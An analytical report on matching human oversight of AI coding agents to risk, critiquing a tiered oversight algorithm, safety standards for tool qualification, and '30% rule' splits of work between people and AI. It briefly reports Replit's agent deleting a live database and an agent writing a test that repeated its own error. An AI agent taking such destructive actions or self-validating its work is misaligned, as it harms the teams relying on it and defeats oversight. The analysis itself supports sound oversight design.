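The ratings place each task in one of three oversight tiers, and all tasks in a tier get the same kind of human control. In Tier 1, the strictest, a person approves the agent's approach before the agent writes anything, and a person reviews the result before it goes live. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code by itself, and a person approves its release. In Tier 3, the agent's code goes live once it passes automatic checks, and people step in only if monitoring shows a problem. Tiers 1 and 2 are forms of generation, and Tier 3 is full execution.

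The program goes through these steps and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the task is strategic, it goes to Tier 1.
2. If it affects customers directly, it goes to Tier 2.
3. If it affects customers indirectly and is irreversible or involves personal data, it goes to Tier 2.
4. If the program's confidence in its ratings is below a set threshold, the task goes to Tier 1.
5. If the code has a direct link to a strategic function, the task goes to Tier 1. If the link runs through other code, it goes to Tier 2.
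6. Any other task goes to Tier 3.

Changing the bank's threshold for approving credit is a strategic task, so an agent does it in Tier 1. Restructuring a rule for detecting money laundering also belongs in Tier 1, even though it affects customers only indirectly. Changing the transfer screen in the mobile app and limiting how often customers' software may contact the bank's systems are Tier 2 tasks. Adding a field to an internal log and setting up automated testing are Tier 3 tasks.

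The transfer screen is close to the boundary. The regulator classes approving transfers as strategic, while Kang rates the screen as non-strategic, presumably because it doesn't decide whether a transfer goes through. If the change also affected that decision, it would belong in Tier 1.

### Where the printed algorithm fails

Kang's two main claims are monotonicity and fail-safety. Monotonicity means that making any feature riskier never weakens oversight. Fail-safety means that no task receives less oversight than its risk warrants if the ratings are correct or the program detects that they are uncertain. Neither claim holds for the algorithm as printed. The tasks below are all invented and non-strategic.

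| Task | Ratings and other facts | Decided at | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete old staff records | Internal, irreversible, personal data | Step 6 | 3 |
| Change an internal tool | Internal, low confidence | Step 4 | 1 |
| Change the same tool after the bank opens it to customers | Direct, low confidence | Step 2 | 2 |
| Change an internal program with a direct link to credit approval | Internal, high confidence | Step 5 | 1 |
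| Change a customer screen with the same link | Direct, high confidence | Step 2 | 2 |

The staff records task ends up in Tier 3 because the algorithm checks reversibility and personal data only when a task affects customers indirectly. Kang reserves Tier 3 for tasks with low risk on every feature, and this task has the highest possible rating on two.

Kang's definition of reversibility concerns harm to customers, so one could argue in defence that a purely internal deletion is never "irreversible". But the program would then rate the loss of the bank's only copy of its staff records as fully reversible, and the task would still go to Tier 3.

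The internal tool shows the problem with the order of the steps. While only staff use the tool, low confidence sends the change to Tier 1. Once customers use it too, the program stops at step 2 and never reaches the confidence test. Oversight weakens as risk rises, which violates monotonicity. Skipping the confidence test also violates fail-safety, since Kang's argument for that property relies on low confidence always leading to Tier 1. A direct link to credit approval causes the same problem in the last two rows.

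Kang's proof of monotonicity covers only the four features, but the algorithm also uses the program's confidence and the links between pieces of code. Monotonicity holds when confidence is high and there are no links to strategic functions. None of Kang's six bank examples exposes a fault, because the four non-strategic tasks are fully reversible and none involves personal data, low confidence or a link to a strategic function.

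A fairly simple repair is to have the program run every test and keep the strictest result instead of stopping at the first match. A further test should send any task that is irreversible or involves personal data to at least Tier 2. Kang recommends that a bank first run the classification without acting on it and compare the results with human judgement. This trial might expose such faults if it includes unusual tasks. Even with these changes, no later step would correct a wrong rating that the program gives with high confidence, a weakness Kang acknowledges.

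### The estimate of speed preserved

Kang estimates that the scheme preserves 84–97% of the speed of agents that work without oversight, with 91% as the central figure. This is the output of a model, and no bank has measured it. Kang assumed what share of tasks would fall into each tier and how fast the work would go there. The central estimate is:

**70% × 98% + 20% × 85% + 10% × 55% = 91.1%**

The terms represent Tiers 3, 2 and 1, in that order. Kang contrasts the result with 45–65% under strict oversight of everything, but that range is the assumed speed of Tier 1.

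Averaging the speeds also makes the result look better. If the shares refer to tasks of equal size that agents do one after another, their times should be added, and a task at 55% of normal speed takes about 1.8 times as long. With the same assumptions, the central figure falls to about 88%, with a range of roughly 78–96%. That would still be a small slowdown for a bank if the assumptions were right, but Kang has no data from production use to support them.

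### When nobody knows the severity beforehand

Both the matrix and Kang's rule require a person or a program to estimate the possible harm before the work begins. Critics can object that this is often impossible.

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports the company's account that AI tools were involved in only one incident, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting on the subject.

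According to Amazon, the AI gave advice and a human acted on it, which is close to the lowest level of AI involvement. A team might well have put a wiki lookup tool in Otten and colleagues' minimal class, which covers retrieval tasks whose errors have no effect on the system. But whether an error affects the system depends on what the reader does with the answer.

One approach is to rate the system that the work affects instead of the task. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary extra controls on changes to roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Maintaining a list of critical systems is much easier than forecasting how severe an error would be in every task, and the list also covers changes that people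 make on an AI's bad advice. However, this approach fails when a change to an unlisted system breaks a listed one.

Predictions based on past changes have improved but still miss many outages. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes an earlier Meta model that caught 27.9% of severe incidents when it flagged the riskiest 10% of changes, and 84.6% when it flagged half. The later model's 40% is better than the earlier 27.9%, but up to 60% of the outages still come from changes it doesn't flag.

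Suppose the team with 100 hours to spend mistakes 10 of its 100 braking changes for harmless ones and reviews 10 harmless changes in their place. Its expected loss rises from 29,500 to about 52,000 euros, still far below the 127,250 euros under equal review. If it misclassifies 44 or more braking changes, equal review is better. A predictor that missed 60% of the serious errors would raise the loss to about 164,000 euros.

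The break-even point depends on invented detection rates, but in general a team can use a fairly weak forecast to decide what to review more closely, and needs a much better one to skip review. Consistent with this, Meta applies extra checks to the riskiest 10% of changes and, for human authors, starts skipping review with only the safest 5%.

When it is unclear which tier a task belongs in, the usual answer is to choose the stricter one. Kang adopts this as a principle, though the printed algorithm doesn't always follow it. Kang also lets a task move to another tier as its record develops. The stricter tier is a sensible default because a needless review takes minutes, while a missed braking error may injure someone. But if most cases are doubtful, the team will again be reviewing nearly everything.

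Liu and colleagues' framework is a strict example of this approach. When they applied it to typical examples of seven kinds of agent, four landed in the highest risk tier, three in the middle tier and none in the lowest. Even a tool that only completes lines of code reached the middle tier, although one of their tables lists its expected tier as the lowest. They defend this strictness by arguing that no number of harmless properties should offset a dangerous one, and that developers who learn of a danger early can build in protection. They also admit that different people may score the same agent differently.

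This approach still helps if the team is unsure how to classify a moderate number of changes. If it can't classify 300 of its 900 other changes and reviews them along with the 100 braking changes, it has 15 minutes for each. That is much less than an hour, but two and a half times what it would have if it reviewed all 1,000 changes equally.

The team can also postpone part of the decision. The choice between generation and full execution can often wait until the change exists. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer networks, proposes a risk score for the finished change:

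**risk = α × blast + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)**

*Blast* is how far the harm could reach, *novelty* is how far the change departs from patterns known to be safe, and *coverage* is how well the tests exercise what has changed. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The agent may carry out the change only if it passes the policy and verification checks and its score does not exceed a threshold.

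When the parts are added together, low risk on some can offset high risk on another. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the approval threshold is 0.6. A new braking threshold that goes to every car has a blast of 1. If its novelty is 0.1 and its coverage 0.9, the score is 0.55, and the agent may release it without approval. A separate upper limit on blast would prevent this. Liu and colleagues similarly do not let low scores offset a high one.

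Even a finished change can be hard to judge. Liu, Jabre and colleagues had Meta's model highlight the two most suspicious blocks of code in changes that had already caused outages. In just 53.85% of cases, the highlighted code covered the lines that experts blamed. A score for the finished change also comes too late if the agent can do harm while it works, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a live database.

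When a team can't predict well how severe an error would be, it can limit the harm an error could do. Meta releases changes in stages and watches for faults, so it can withdraw a bad change before it reaches everyone. A car maker could send new software to a few test vehicles first. Other kinds of engineering offer fewer chances to do this. A construction firm can't check a load calculation by building a small part of the bridge, so it needs to be more cautious when it doesn't know how severe an error would be.

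## How safety standards match tool checks to possible harm

Makers of cars and aircraft had to decide how far to trust automatic tools long before they had language models. A compiler, for instance, translates an engineer's code into instructions that a processor can run. If the compiler makes a mistake, correct braking code can become a faulty program, and the engineer won't find the error by rereading her code. Translating the code by hand isn't practical, so safety standards set out when a team may rely on a tool and what evidence the team needs first. Engineers call the work of producing this evidence "tool qualification."

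Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, distinguishes tools that can introduce an error, such as compilers, from tools that can fail to detect one, such as programs that check code against a set of rules. The evidence a tool needs also depends on how people use its output. The team can relax or drop the qualification requirements for a compiler if someone checks its output by hand, but a rule checker must meet stricter requirements if the team uses it to justify skipping some tests.

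### Road vehicles: ISO 26262

ISO's *Road vehicles*, the standard better known as ISO 26262, covers confidence in software tools in its Part 8. A team rates each tool on two scales:

- **Tool impact (TI):** TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle nor fail to detect one, and TI2 if it can do either.
- **Tool error detection (TD):** how confident the team is that it will prevent or detect the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 low or unknown.

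The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool is TCL1 if its detection rating is TD1, TCL2 if it is TD2, and TCL3 if it is TD3. Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, these ratings apply to one use of a tool within a project, so the same tool can have a different level in another use.

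Sources interpret the name "confidence level" differently, which causes some confusion. Bagnara describes TCL1 as low confidence, meaning the confidence required in the tool itself. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes it as high confidence, which seems to mean the confidence that the team already has in the result. TCL1 requires the least work under both interpretations.

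ISO 26262 accounts for the severity of a failure through the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most dangerous failures. The ASIL and the tool confidence level (TCL) together determine which qualification methods the standard recommends. Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes four methods. A team can document past use of the tool for the same purpose under similar conditions, assess the supplier's development process, test the tool, or show that the supplier developed it to a safety standard.

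For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, the standard highly recommends testing the tool or using one developed to a safety standard. It less strongly recommends relying on a record of past use or an assessment of the supplier's process. Siemens, which sells tools it qualifies by testing, argues that auditing a process doesn't prove that anyone followed it.

### One code generator in three arrangements

Suppose the car maker uses an AI code generator to write the software that switches the car to its friction brakes, a function it has rated ASIL D. The generator could write a wrong threshold, so its tool impact is TI2 however the team uses it. The rest of the generator's classification depends on what happens to the code afterwards.

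| What the team does with the generated code | Detection | Level | Qualification of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges it as soon as it compiles | TD3 | TCL3 | Required, preferably by testing the generator or having it developed to a safety standard |
| Runs independent tests that would expose some kinds of error | TD2 | TCL2 | Required |
| Runs independent tests that it has good reason to believe would expose the generator's errors | TD1 | TCL1 | Not required |

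The tests have to be independent, meaning they don't share the generator's mistakes. The agent that misread "below 12" as metres per second repeated the mistake in its own test, so that test can't detect it. The faulty code would fail a test that an engineer wrote from the requirement.

The tests must also exercise everything the tool produced. Bagnara warns that tests which fully cover the code an engineer wrote, by a strict measure of coverage, may exercise only 50–80% of the compiled code. In one of his examples, a single test runs every line of a short function but misses part of the compiled code after the compiler rearranges the function to run faster. Similarly, an AI might add behaviour that nobody requested, and tests written from the requirements could easily miss it.

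The standard doesn't define how much confidence counts as "high confidence", and Siemens calls the detection rating subjective, so two teams could rate the same tests differently. The program that runs the tests needs its own rating, because it can also fail to detect an error. A team that adds a check therefore needs less evidence that the generator is reliable, but it also needs evidence that the check works.

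In general, the evidence a tool needs depends on how much harm an error could do and whether a later step would catch it. In the formula for expected loss, these two factors are the loss per undetected error and the detection probability.

The other two factors, error rate and number of tasks, do not affect the TCL directly. The impact rating records whether a tool can cause an error, however rarely, so a model that makes fewer errors is still rated TI2. The number of tasks affects the TCL only by changing how likely errors are to be detected. If the generator begins to produce five times as much code and the testers can't keep up, the team can no longer justify TD1, even though the tool hasn't changed.

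Severity doesn't affect the TCL either, so a tool whose errors are detected reliably enough doesn't need qualification, even at ASIL D. The ASIL still influences how the team must design, write and test the product itself.

### Aircraft and industrial equipment

DO-178C is the standard for aircraft software, and DO-330 covers tool qualification. The FAA published an earlier report on qualifying development tools, including automatic code generators, under the previous version, DO-178B. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) bases its guidance on DO-178C, and its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, largely matches it.

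A company that wants to rely on a tool's output without fully verifying it must qualify the tool, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). How strict the qualification must be depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the software's assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists the resulting tool qualification levels (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5, the least strict. The table shows the two criteria most relevant to AI that writes or reviews code.

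| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, when its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company relies on it to drop or reduce other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI that writes level A flight-control code would need TQL-1 if nobody verifies its output. An AI reviewer that the company uses to justify dropping another check would need only TQL-4. If people fully verify the code the generator writes, it needs no qualification. DO-178C thus treats verification as either done or not done, while ISO 26262 has three grades of error detection.

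According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document*, industries outside aviation can also adopt DO-330 by setting their own criteria for choosing among its five levels.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, sorts tools into three classes by what their output can affect. UL (2024) describes class T2 as tools that can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the executable software, such as a program that measures test coverage. Class T3 covers tools whose output contributes to that software, such as an optimising compiler. This leaves T1 for tools that can do neither. An AI reviewer that only comments would presumably be T2, and an AI code generator would be T3. For a T3 tool, a team needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation.

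Unlike a TCL, the class doesn't change when a team adds a later check. An unsigned comment under Iskande's article claims that the people revising IEC 61508 are trying to make checks on a tool's output a more explicit option.

Under the railway standard EN 50128, which Bagnara quotes, a team that replaces manual work with a tool can show that the output is sound by the same steps it would use if a person had done the work. For AI-written code, this would mean the usual reviews and tests.

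### How engineers apply the rules to language models

These standards can cover a language model without a new category, because a team can treat it as another tool that may introduce or miss errors. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, if qualified people verify the output within an approved process. People disagree about how much verification is enough and who or what should do it.

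*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026), by two engineers at the chip company NVIDIA, first describes an AI tool that can't edit anything. The tool reads the software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles, and flags those that seem wrong, incomplete or inconsistent. An engineer then decides what to do. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that comparing all the relevant documents by hand would involve tens of millions of pairs and take tens of thousands of working days.

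They divide the tool's operation into eight phases. Five are deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), two are mixed, and only one relies mainly on the language model. For each phase, they ask which errors could reach the output and what would stop them. They also tune the tool to favor false alarms over missed defects, because an unnecessary second look at a requirement takes little effort.

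Di Miscio and Saracino rate the tool TI2 and TD1 themselves and expect an assessment to confirm it as TCL1. The TD1 rating depends partly on people and later activities catching what the tool misses. They list automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, among the risks. If engineers stopped reading the requirements that the tool hadn't flagged, one of the reasons for TD1 would disappear. To guard against this, they don't accept the tool's findings as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. They also want AI review tools to prove reliable before AI generates any requirements.

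Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, would give AI much more of the work. In this proposal for ISO 26262 projects, which Slotosch calls primarily theoretical, AI tools design the software's architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. Conventional checks, such as static analysis (which examines code without running it) and measurements of test coverage, then validate the AI's output, so people rarely have to intervene.

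These checks work the same way every time, but they would not catch the wrong braking threshold. The code with 12 metres per second is valid, so static analysis would not flag it. The agent's own test runs the relevant lines, so coverage looks good too. A toolchain like this needs at least one check that compares the result with what the engineer meant, and it isn't clear that another AI could do this without repeating the mistake.

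Sources disagree on what TCL1 means. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High-Risk AI Applications* says that a team using a TCL1 tool must manually verify everything it produces. The ISO 26262 definition requires only high confidence that some measure will prevent or detect the tool's errors, and Siemens accepts that checks built into a workflow can justify TCL1. Siemens' reading fits the definition better. It could even allow full execution if the team shows that its automatic checks are strong enough.

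LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises teams to treat the whole AI workflow as a tool, determine its tool confidence level (TCL), and record where each AI-written item came from. LHP considers an item unfit for a safety case if it came from an undated session with no record of the prompt or model, even if its content is correct. It says many teams generate first and think about such records later, when the information may be gone.

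*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) examines how culture and psychology influence trust in engineering tools built on language models. Thomas and Wagner see a risk both in relying on such tools too much and in rejecting them without good reason. A team that refused any tool containing an unqualified model would also lose uses like the requirements reviewer, where people still make every change.

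### Why a language model is hard to qualify

A team can avoid qualifying an AI model by checking its output, but it must then keep checking. To stop, it would have to qualify the model, which is much harder than qualifying a compiler.

The T3 requirement that a tool should conform to its specification is hard to apply to an AI tool, because the specification would have to cover any request in ordinary language. The C programming language has a published standard, so a tester can work out what a compiler should do with a given program. Bagnara puts the number of tests needed for a compiler in the tens of thousands. No equivalent standard defines the correct response to a request to "smooth the changeover at low speed", and engineers might disagree about whether a particular answer is right.

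Another problem is that a model can give different answers to the same request. Di Miscio and Saracino say that this lack of reproducibility conflicts with what ISO 26262 expects of safety-critical work. If a model gets a certain request wrong in 1% of attempts, a single test will usually miss the mistake, and the team would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Testing 10,000 such requests would take about three million runs. A computer could do them, but a person or program would have to judge every answer.

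When the supplier updates the model, the tool's qualification has to be revisited. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that each new version of a tool needs qualifying again, which is slow and expensive. Siemens likewise rejects any certificate that claims to cover future versions, and says that a change requires at least a review of the reasons for the earlier qualification. A record of past use doesn't avoid the problem, because it applies only to the version that was used.

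A team could keep one version of the model and configure it to always give the same answer to the same request. This would prevent changes caused by updates and variation between runs, but the team would miss later improvements. The answers could still be wrong, and the next request will usually be new. Otten and colleagues warn of "prompt brittleness", where a small change of wording can greatly and unexpectedly alter the output. Bagnara notes that changing one compiler option can also have important consequences, but the problem is milder there because a compiler has a fixed list of options, while a request can be phrased in unlimited ways.

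*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* calls for regulators and AI experts to adapt the standards together, for example by requiring teams to monitor a model's uncertainty as it generates code. This would help only if uncertainty is higher when the model is wrong, and the agent that misread the unit might have had low uncertainty.

Qt's *Axivion for AI-Powered Workflows* states that current generative models can't meet the qualification requirements for verification tools. Qt has an interest in saying this because it sells a code checker that contains no AI, but the difficulties above make the claim plausible for now. The claim doesn't rule out tools like the one at NVIDIA, which gives advice and doesn't replace any other check. ISO has marked Part 8 for revision, and the new version could explain how the clause on tools applies to language models.

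### When there is no time for a later check

The tool rules mainly cover work that someone can check before the product is used. AI that helps run a plant may leave no time for this check, so nuclear regulators have considered autonomy together with the consequences of failure. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), uses these two factors to sort AI systems into four regions.

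| | AI informs or assists human decisions | AI decides, with human supervision or little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has minimal or no impact on safety or security** | Region 1: there may be more flexibility in how operators deploy the AI | Region 2: people may have less time to respond to faults, and the operator has to keep performance from degrading |
| **Failure could have a significant impact** | Region 3: people can verify the output before acting on it, and need a robust process for doing so | Region 4: people may be unable to verify the output in time, so the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the harm |

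An AI that helps to design a safety system may belong in region 3, and one that optimises a reactor's control and protection may belong in region 4. The columns resemble the autonomy levels in Otten and colleagues' matrix, but regions 3 and 4 differ in whether anyone can verify the output within a reasonable time. By the same reasoning, an agent that proposes a change to braking software would be in region 3, and one that sends the change straight to cars on the road would be in region 4.

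Much like the older standards, the regulators ask whether a tool can introduce a fault or miss one, and whether someone can verify its output by other means. They suggest starting with existing nuclear standards for software tools, but note that the industry's safety standards were not written with AI in mind. They also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, and consider some possible failures so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify.

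The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators would not bind the others. It also doesn't quantify the risk.

One of its examples shows how an operator could choose the wrong row. An AI analyses data on a nuclear power station's turbine and recommends doing some maintenance less often. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, which puts extra strain on the reactor's safety systems. An operator who considered only the turbine would rate an AI failure as minor and might check the AI's advice too lightly.

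## Fixed percentage splits between human and machine

Estimating how much harm an error could do takes time, and the estimate may be wrong. Some organisations would rather fix the AI's share of the work in advance. A manager might give AI 30% of her team's work, or 70%, and leave the rest to people.

### The "30% rule"

Business advice often calls this the "30% rule for AI", but writers disagree about who gets the 30%.

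Sharma's *What is the 30% rule for AI?*, written for the training company upGrad, assigns about 30% of tasks to AI and the other 70% to people. The AI takes repetitive, low-risk work such as sorting data or drafting code, and people approve its output before anyone uses it. SlashGear's *What Is The 30% Rule For AI?* reverses the split, giving AI 70% of the work and leaving people the 30% that needs creativity and judgement. A manager who followed SlashGear's version of the rule would hand over more than twice as much work as one who followed Sharma's.

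Nobody seems to know where the rule came from. SlashGear calls its origins "hard to trace", and Sharma says no person or institution formally introduced it. BGR's *What Is The 30% Rule For AI?* suggests it may have begun in education, where students try to keep their essays below a 30% AI score in Turnitin, a program that checks written work for copying and AI use. BGR bases this account only on unnamed online reports, and Turnitin doesn't define such a threshold. If the account is right, a 30% limit on AI in essays became a 70% share for AI in offices.

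According to Plushcap's *Could you tell me about the 30% rule in AI?*, a summary of a software vendor's blog post, AI should do at most 30% of a student's work but 70% of an employee's. The same post also uses "30% rule" for a rule about how much of a model's data should represent the target population.

### Percentages attached to levels

Other guides attach a percentage to each level of AI involvement. *Automation Levels L0-L3*, a chapter in an unsigned guide to automotive software processes, gives percentages for the three levels above fully manual work.

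| Level in the guide | Closest of the four levels | Human share | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 AI-Assisted | Suggestion | 75%: decisions and most of the work | 25%: suggestions |
| L2 High Automation | Generation | 30%: review and approval | 70%: producing the work |
| L3 Full Automation | Full execution | 10%: monitoring | 90%: carrying out the work |

By these figures, the version of the 30% rule that gives AI 30% of the work corresponds roughly to suggestion, and the version that gives it 70% to generation.

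The guide presents the percentages as shares of effort, but it's unclear how anyone would measure them. An agent might take two minutes to write a change that a person needs an hour to review. The person would then account for nearly all the time, although the guide would put her share at about 30%.

Another chapter, *The AI Automation Framework*, calls the percentages for each level "illustrative" and says they vary with the task, the team and the tool. The team chooses a level by the impact an AI error would have, not by the percentages: manual work or L1 for high impact, L1 or L2 for medium, and L2 or L3 for low. The guide also requires a record of accuracy before a team moves up a level.

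### Osmani's "70% problem"

People sometimes confuse these rules with the "70% problem", which Addy Osmani, an engineer at Google, described in a late 2024 essay of the same name. He observed that people who aren't engineers can use AI to build about 70% of a program surprisingly quickly and then get stuck. They ask the AI to fix a small bug, the fix breaks something else, and repairing that creates two more problems. They don't understand the code well enough to break out of the cycle.

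Osmani (2025), in *Beyond Vibe Coding*, takes the figure from a social media post by Peter Yang, who was describing his own experience as a non-engineer rather than reporting a measurement.

Osmani was describing where AI tends to stall, not recommending that it get 70% of the work. His observation is an argument against using the same percentage for output and effort. In a later version of *The 70% Problem*, he says the last 30% takes longer than the first 70%. It includes rare inputs that crash the program, security flaws, and connections to the rest of the system. If the AI produces 70% of a program in an hour and an engineer needs three hours for the rest, the AI's part took 25% of the total time.

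### The case for a fixed split

A fixed split is easy to explain and requires no risk assessment. A manager can also use it to budget people's time. If people are to do 30% of a 1,000-hour project, she needs 300 hours from them.

A fixed split also works without a forecast of severity, which is its main advantage over a risk matrix. Suppose a team can't tell which of its 100 changes are dangerous. If it gives AI 30 of them at random instead of 70, the expected loss from the AI's errors falls by 57%, however severe an error is, as long as the error rate and detection probability stay the same. Reviewers also have fewer AI changes to check. Sharma makes a similar case for limiting AI at first, because its errors can spread faster than human mistakes.

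Reserving some work for people may also help them learn and keep skills such as debugging, which the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less well. A team that keeps 30% of its programming for people gives them regular practice, but that practice has to include the skills they need for review. People won't learn to debug if their share of the work is only meetings and approvals.

In another version of the rule, the 30% is a share of the budget. BGR describes it as spending 30% of a company's AI investment on data quality and governance, and Sharma includes testing and monitoring. This version might reduce losses more than either split of the work, because part of the money pays for finding errors.

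### What the percentage counts

A team that wants to give AI 30% of its work first has to decide what to count. Suppose an agent writes 180 lines of the fix for the car's jolt, and the engineer adds 20. The agent works for 15 minutes. The engineer spends three hours diagnosing the fault, correcting the code and trying it in a car, and she makes every decision about how the brakes should behave. The AI's share of the work is 90% if the team counts lines, about 8% if it counts time, and zero if it counts those decisions.

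Published figures for AI-written code have the same problem. Anthropic reported in its IPO prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't make clear how much of the code went into use without human edits, and no outside party has verified the figure.

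Google's figure comes from its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*. GitHub's comes from a report that Rojas (2026) covers in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* gives a figure for the Russian technology company Yandex. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, and Sonar, which sells code checkers, each surveyed developers and asked them to estimate their own shares. The surveys are reported in @IT's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), respectively.

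| Source | AI share | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infobae | Over 90% | Contributions to Anthropic's code | September 2026 |
| Sostav | 90% | New lines of code at Yandex, made with AI | November 2026 |
| Pichai | 75% | New code at Google, generated by AI and approved by engineers | April 2026 |
| @IT | 47% | Developers' code at work, generated entirely by agents | Mid-2026 |
| EconoTimes | 42% | Developers' code, generated or significantly assisted by AI | 2025 |
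| Rojas | Over 40% | Pull requests on GitHub, started by agents | September 2026 |

These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things in different groups of people. EconoTimes warns against averaging such numbers into a share for the whole industry for the same reason.

Even within one survey, the AI's share of the code depends on how it is defined. JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers about their code from the previous month. On average, agents alone had generated 47% of it, developers had written 38% with AI help, and 27% without AI. The total is 112% because JetBrains calculated the averages from the midpoints of answer ranges. A team with these averages could put the AI's share at 47%, or at about 73% if it counts everything except the unaided code.

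A figure can also lose its definition as people repeat it. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, commented on how much of the company's code AI was writing. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports his figure as 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, while Fortune (2026) reports it as about 30% of the code at Microsoft.

### Two teams with the same split

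Even a well-defined share doesn't determine the risk. Suppose two teams each give AI 70 of their 100 changes. In both teams, 5% of the AI's changes contain an error, and the checks find 80% of those errors. A missed error costs $1,000 in minor code and $1 million in critical code.

The first team gives AI only minor changes:

**70 × 5% × 20% × $1,000 = $700**

The second team gives it 60 minor changes and 10 critical ones:

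**(60 × 5% × 20% × $1,000) + (10 × 5% × 20% × $1,000,000) = $100,600**

Both teams follow the 70/30 version of the rule, but the expected loss from the AI's work is about 144 times as high for the second team.

Suppose the second team's manager finds this too risky. If she cuts the AI's share to 30% by taking back 40 minor changes, the expected loss falls by $400, to $100,200. If she instead takes back only the 10 critical changes, the AI keeps 60% of the work and the expected loss falls to $600. Sharma largely avoids this problem by assigning AI the low-risk tasks first, but then the choice of tasks protects the team and the percentage adds little.

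The calculation leaves out errors that people make. People still have to write the 10 critical changes. If they make as many errors as the AI and the checks find no more of them, the team loses the same $100,000. Taking the work back from the AI helps only if people write it more carefully or the team checks it better. For example, if the checks found 98% of the errors in those 10 changes, the expected loss from them would be $10,000.

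Finding more errors would help whether a person or the AI wrote the changes, but a percentage split doesn't measure how many errors a team finds. Two teams might both assign 30% of the work to humans. One might use that 30% to test the AI's work, while the other might use it to write separate features and accept the AI's changes without reading them. The first team is working at the generation level and the second at full execution.

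### When the share becomes a target

The cautious version of the 30% rule sets an upper limit on AI's share, but some companies have set a minimum instead. TechSpot, citing internal documents, reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the fourth quarter of 2025. MobileSyrup reports that for 2026, Meta expected 65% of the engineers in one part of the company to write 75% of their code with AI.

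A minimum can push risky work towards AI, because an engineer can meet it without considering how much harm an error could do. An engineer who is below target at the end of a quarter has a reason to give an agent the braking change she would otherwise have written herself. If the target counts lines, she also has a reason to accept long code where a few lines would do. Neither report shows that this happened at Meta, and a company may want a target to overcome reluctance to try a useful tool.

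A target for the share of developers who use AI, rather than the share of code it writes, is less likely to have this effect. Yandex wanted at least 75% of its developers to use AI regularly by the end of 2026 and, according to Sostav, reached that in September. A developer can count towards such a target by asking AI to explain a function, and still write all the critical code herself.

### Why a fixed figure goes out of date

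The share of AI-written code has risen so fast that any fixed figure soon looks arbitrary. At Google, it was 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. If Google had set a 30% limit in October 2024, the share about 18 months later would have been two and a half times that limit. Rojas reports that agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September.

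Osmani had to revise his own number. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, he quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who over a few weeks in late 2025 went from writing about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete to leaving 80% to agents. Osmani notes that this may apply more to new or personal projects than to old software.

However, a company that passes 30% hasn't shown that doing so was safe. Google's engineers approved the code that AI wrote, so AI's share could triple without any move to full execution. That share also doesn't measure how many errors the engineers missed. A lower error rate would be a better reason to raise a limit. If a new model makes half as many errors per change, a team can give it 70 changes instead of 35 for the same expected loss, provided the changes are equally critical and reviewers still find the same proportion of errors.

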